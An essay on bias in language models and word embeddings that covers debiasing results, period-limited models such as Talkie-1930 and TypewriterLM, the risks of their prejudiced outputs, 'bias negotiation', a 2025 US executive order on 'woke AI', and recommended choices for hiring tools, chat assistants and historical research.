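Averaged over ten trials, the association of science with men and the arts with women fell from an effect size of 0.577 to 0.461. The association of weapons with unpleasant words and musical instruments with pleasant ones fell from 1.04 to 0.964. Accuracy on analogies stayed at about 35%. These are small reductions on a small corpus, without significance tests. The procedure also has to be run again for every new measure of bias.

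The adjusted embedding is also no more useful to a historian than any other partly debiased one, because the association is weaker than in the texts. A historian would want the list of $\beta$ values, which identifies the documents that link science with men, and could then check whether they are biographies of physicists or opinion pieces about women's abilities. Publishing that list with the unedited vectors would document the bias without deleting any of it.

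### Steering a model toward a perspective

Steering a model comes down to one addition:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal vector at some layer, $v$ is the direction for a concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Nelson and Einhorn tried it with a feature for cats in one of Google's Gemma models. The answers were coherent and recognisably cat-like at a strength of 192, but became incoherent at 300.

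Sociologists would need much more than this. A cat feature is easy to recognise, but the outlook of a nineteenth-century factory worker combines work, religion, family, politics and much else. Nelson and Einhorn point out that even if researchers find a direction for gender or age, steering a model along it may not change its answers the way gender or age changes people's views. A steered model could produce the stereotype of a suffragist, and a researcher who expected the stereotype might take it as confirmation.

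Telling a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier is simpler, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this does not reliably remove what the model learned about later events. That knowledge is especially likely to remain when it bears on a question only indirectly. For example, a model told that the year is 1910 may avoid mentioning women's suffrage in the United States but still write about women voters as if their victory were inevitable.

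### Models that stop at 1913 and 1930

A model that never saw later texts has less to forget. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie-1930, which learned from English-language texts published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, which stops before the First World War. The method also works outside English, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) shows with models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word:

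| | Talkie-1930 | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 31 December 1930 | 1913 |
| Size | 13 billion parameters | 7.24 billion parameters |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, journals, patents and case law | 54 billion tokens, 97.7% of them from Harvard Library's books |
| Main purpose | Testing how models forecast events and generalise beyond their training data | Studying the past without hindsight |
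| Known anachronisms | Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War, the United Nations | The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 |

Neither team set out mainly to study gender or race. Talkie's makers want to know, for example, whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to program. They chose 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works published up to then.

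The anachronisms come from misdated texts. Luo and colleagues traced both of TypewriterLM's anachronisms to long-running publications that the library had catalogued under the year the series began. The 1964 volume of a journal founded in 1890 could therefore end up in a corpus that was supposed to stop at 1913. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books can also bring in later text.

Researchers asked several historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025 to measure how much the models knew about events after their cut-offs. Talkie's chat version showed some real knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it. One chat version of TypewriterLM scored 20.3% and 0.6%. The low scores on later events are only partly reassuring, because a model that can recall just a fifth of the events it should know will also reveal little of any later knowledge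 it has.

Leaked values would matter more than leaked dates to a scholar of gender, and Luo and colleagues say the values are hard to detect. A wrong date is easy to look up, but no reference book lists what a model from 1913 should output about married women who work. Chat training is a likely route for such values. Talkie's makers trained it to converse partly on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but they also had Anthropic's Claude grade its answers and converse with it. They acknowledge this makes its behaviour less true to the period. After chat training, an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

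The TypewriterLM team was stricter. Claude wrote questions for the smaller of two training sets, but each answer could use only words from its historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". This rule controls vocabulary better than judgement, because a modern system still helped decide which questions and answers to keep. The base models, which both teams released, are probably the better starting point for studying prejudice.

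### Whose past the models represent

A cut-off sets the latest date in a corpus, but most of the text may be older. When Nelson and Einhorn questioned Talkie, its assumptions and language seemed closer to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than to 1930. Most of TypewriterLM's training text also dates from 1800 to 1900. A historian who treats Talkie's answers as typical of 1930 could therefore date a change in attitudes several decades too late.

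The social limits are harder to see. TypewriterLM's corpus is weighted towards US publications, with some British material and almost nothing from the rest of the English-speaking world. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) argues that Talkie mostly reflects the white, male and wealthy writers who dominated print. It notes that many people left only handwritten records or none, and that libraries have digitised only part of what was printed. This is plausible, but Talkie's makers have not released the training data, so nobody outside the team can measure the imbalance.

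*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test. The researchers wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and deliberately sought books by women, an autobiography by a formerly enslaved man and books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. Each question specifies whose perspective the answer should reflect. In one, a model must say how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu credited Indians who had founded a college long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A wrong option, taken from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both are real statements from the period, so a model has to distinguish between perspectives as well as dates.

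The researchers checked how often each open model gave the highest probability to an authentic answer. Talkie's makers also released a twin with the same design, trained on modern web text with the same amount of computing, which talkie's download page offers for comparisons of this kind:

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Answering from a given perspective | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
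| Talkie-1930, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Modern twin, base model | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Training on historical text clearly helps, since the twin models differ in little else. But each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would succeed roughly 13% to 25% of the time. Talkie's 24.9% on questions about perspective is no better than the top of that range. Qwen's scores below it suggest that a modern model tends to pick wrong answers written in modern language.

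When the models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than the historical ones, but no model was fully persuasive. For now, a historian can compare the probabilities Talkie assigns to different statements, much as earlier researchers compared distances in an embedding, but what Talkie says in conversation is weaker evidence. The benchmark cannot show whether a model thinks as people in the past did because, as Nelson and Einhorn point out, researchers want these models precisely to study beliefs they cannot observe in any other way.

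### The risk of releasing old prejudices

Polay and colleagues asked the language model Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. The answer was no, and that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. Another answer described women as intellectually inferior to men. The website presents the model as coming from 1930, so a casual user could read these answers as what everyone believed then, although Black parents would have disagreed with the first and many women with the second.

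This can mislead people about the past as well as insult them. A generated answer may look like a letter or an editorial, but a historian can't treat it as one because it has no author, date or place of publication. In earlier work that Underwood and colleagues cite, readers could tell authentic passages from imitations when they saw the two side by side, but couldn't always judge a passage on its own. Someone could present Talkie's sentences as historical quotations, either by mistake or to make an invented racist tradition look real.

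After the release, Talkie's makers added a second model that flags offensive exchanges and hides them behind a button marked "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues consider this inadequate and want training data released, historians involved in the design, and a warning that the answers give a narrow view of the past. They also mention training the model itself to avoid offensive answers, which is standard for chat products but would remove the evidence that researchers need to study prejudice. Filtering the public website while leaving the base model unedited serves the public and researchers better, and a more informative warning would improve this approach.

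The filter protects only visitors to the website. Anyone can download and reuse both versions of Talkie under an Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026). A determined racist can already find old prejudices in any large library, so the models add risk mainly because they can produce unlimited amounts of fluent new text. Luo and colleagues expect this risk to grow as the models improve, and promise warnings and safeguards in future public releases.

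### From bias mitigation to bias negotiation

Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, think developers of chat models put too much effort into suppressing gender and race. They want models to reason about when a person's identity matters. They describe this "bias negotiation" as a complement to existing methods rather than the replacement their title suggests, though the two sometimes conflict.

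One example is a model that helps to assess a child's behaviour. Boys and girls often show distress differently, and teachers and doctors are quicker to suspect ADHD or autism in some children than in others. A model that ignores gender could repeat the errors that have left girls undiagnosed, while one that relies on it too heavily could treat a particular girl as a stereotype. The model should therefore weigh the harm of ignoring identity against the harm of using it. It can ask a question, express uncertainty, explain the role of institutions, decline to use identity, or revise its answer when the user objects.

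To show that models contain the necessary knowledge, the researchers asked GPT-4o to guess whether women or men had written angry reviews of doctors. With a plain prompt, it guessed "woman" almost every time and was right for 53% of the reviews. When the prompt drew attention to emotion and style, accuracy rose to 62%. Among the 79 reviews where it cited such evidence, it was right 70% of the time but still mistook 42% of the men for women. The experiment shows that the model has learned patterns in how women and men write, but that those patterns are unreliable for judging one person.

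The researchers then interviewed five chatbots in November 2024. The chatbots could discuss stereotypes, inequality and the need for balance, but this is weak evidence that they exercise good judgement. They applied their principles inconsistently and often fell back on general statements about fairness.

The proposal's main weakness is that someone has to choose a moral position. Dunivin and colleagues accept that nobody can say whether a model negotiated well without first deciding which harms count and whose interests come first. Someone at the company would make that decision, and the model would apply it in millions of private conversations. Outsiders can recalculate a bias score, crude as it is, but they would find it much harder to check whether a model had raised race at the right moments. Ordinary debiasing also depends on a moral position, though, and usually an unstated one. That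 is a good reason to try negotiation in settings where users can see the reasoning and object to it, which a rejected job applicant cannot do.

### Who decides what counts as bias

Governments have begun to make this choice. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers to factual questions and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

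The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI. As parts of it, the order lists "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". It also lists the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, as when an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures. Scholars who oppose removal would also object to distorting facts, but they explain those facts with several of the theories the order calls ideology. A model trained to negotiate bias as Dunivin and colleagues propose would point out structural inequality where it is relevant, and might therefore fail the neutrality test.

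In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The two principles were supposed to be part of federal contracts for language models by late 2026. The order does not bind companies that sell only to private customers, and it does not require anyone to delete associations from an embedding. Its effect on research is likely to be indirect. A company that sells one model to both the government and the public may train it to avoid structural explanations of racial inequality altogether, because the company cannot be sure which ones an official will consider ideological. Another president could revoke the order and set a different standard, which is a practical reason to keep an original version that has not been altered to fit any current definition of bias.

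### Three cases

The same four questions lead to different choices for a hiring tool, a chat assistant and a historical study:

| Question | CV-screening tool | Public chat assistant | Study of nineteenth-century newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Applicants, who rarely see how the tool ranked them | Users and the people its answers describe | Mainly readers of the research |
| Is gender or race the object of study? | Only in an audit | In some conversations | Yes |
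| Can the original be kept? | Yes | Yes, if the company stores the base model | Yes |
| Can people catch harm at the output? | Only by comparing many decisions | Partly | Mostly, before publication |
| Reasonable choice | Remove the signal during scoring | Keep the knowledge and control the answers | Remove nothing |

Suppose a CV-screening tool recommends 12% of 1,000 male applicants and 9% of 1,000 equally qualified women for interview. Thirty women have lost an interview, and none of them could tell this from her own rejection, so the company has to prevent the bias before the tool ranks applicants. It can remove gender and race information inside its own classifier, or edit the model's internal vectors while it runs, as Karvonen and Marks did. Factual and stereotypical gender information overlap inside models, so some factual information will also be lost. That matters little here, because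 comparing CVs with job descriptions rarely depends on the fact that a sister is female.

The company still needs each applicant's gender and race for its audits. If it deletes this data everywhere, it can no longer compare the 12% with the 9%. It should store the data separately from the CVs, keep it out of the scoring and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model, because newer models may favour a different group. The company has to pay for these checks, but skipping them would harm applicants.

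**The public chat assistant.** Tangermann and Christian reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (August 2026) that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, were giving overtly racist answers about being alone with people from certain groups. Such answers can reach many people before anyone corrects them, and no user needs them for research. The company should stop them through training and output filters.

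Erasing race or gender from the model would be a poor solution, because other users may ask about the history of segregation or need a translation with the correct gender. It could also make some biased answers harder to prevent, since the aligned Llama model that overlooked race gave more stereotyped pairings. Bias negotiation has a reasonable role here, unlike in hiring. If someone asks for career advice, the assistant can ask whether discrimination is a concern instead of assuming it from the person's name. The company should also test whether its filters block factual questions about racism, and keep the base model for researchers. It would have to pay for storage and controlled access, but refusing to do so would hinder scholars' work.

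A historian studying how newspapers wrote about Black and White women between 1830 and 1900 should train embeddings on the newspapers and leave the gender and race signals in, because they are the subject of the study. Training separate embeddings for each decade, and for Black-owned and White-owned newspapers where enough text survives, would keep the historian from mistaking a change in who was writing for a change in opinion. The historian should also check how often the words for each group appear, since rare words can seem more negative than they are.

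Poor transcription may distort this study more than any debiasing would. Levine and colleagues found that a language model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts. A historian should therefore compare a sample of the text with the page images, especially for smaller newspapers with damaged pages.

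Quotations of racist language can still hurt readers, but the historian chooses them and can explain who wrote them and who objected. But if the library that owns the newspapers also uses the embedding to run its public search engine, it should use a debiased copy for the search engine and give the historian the original.
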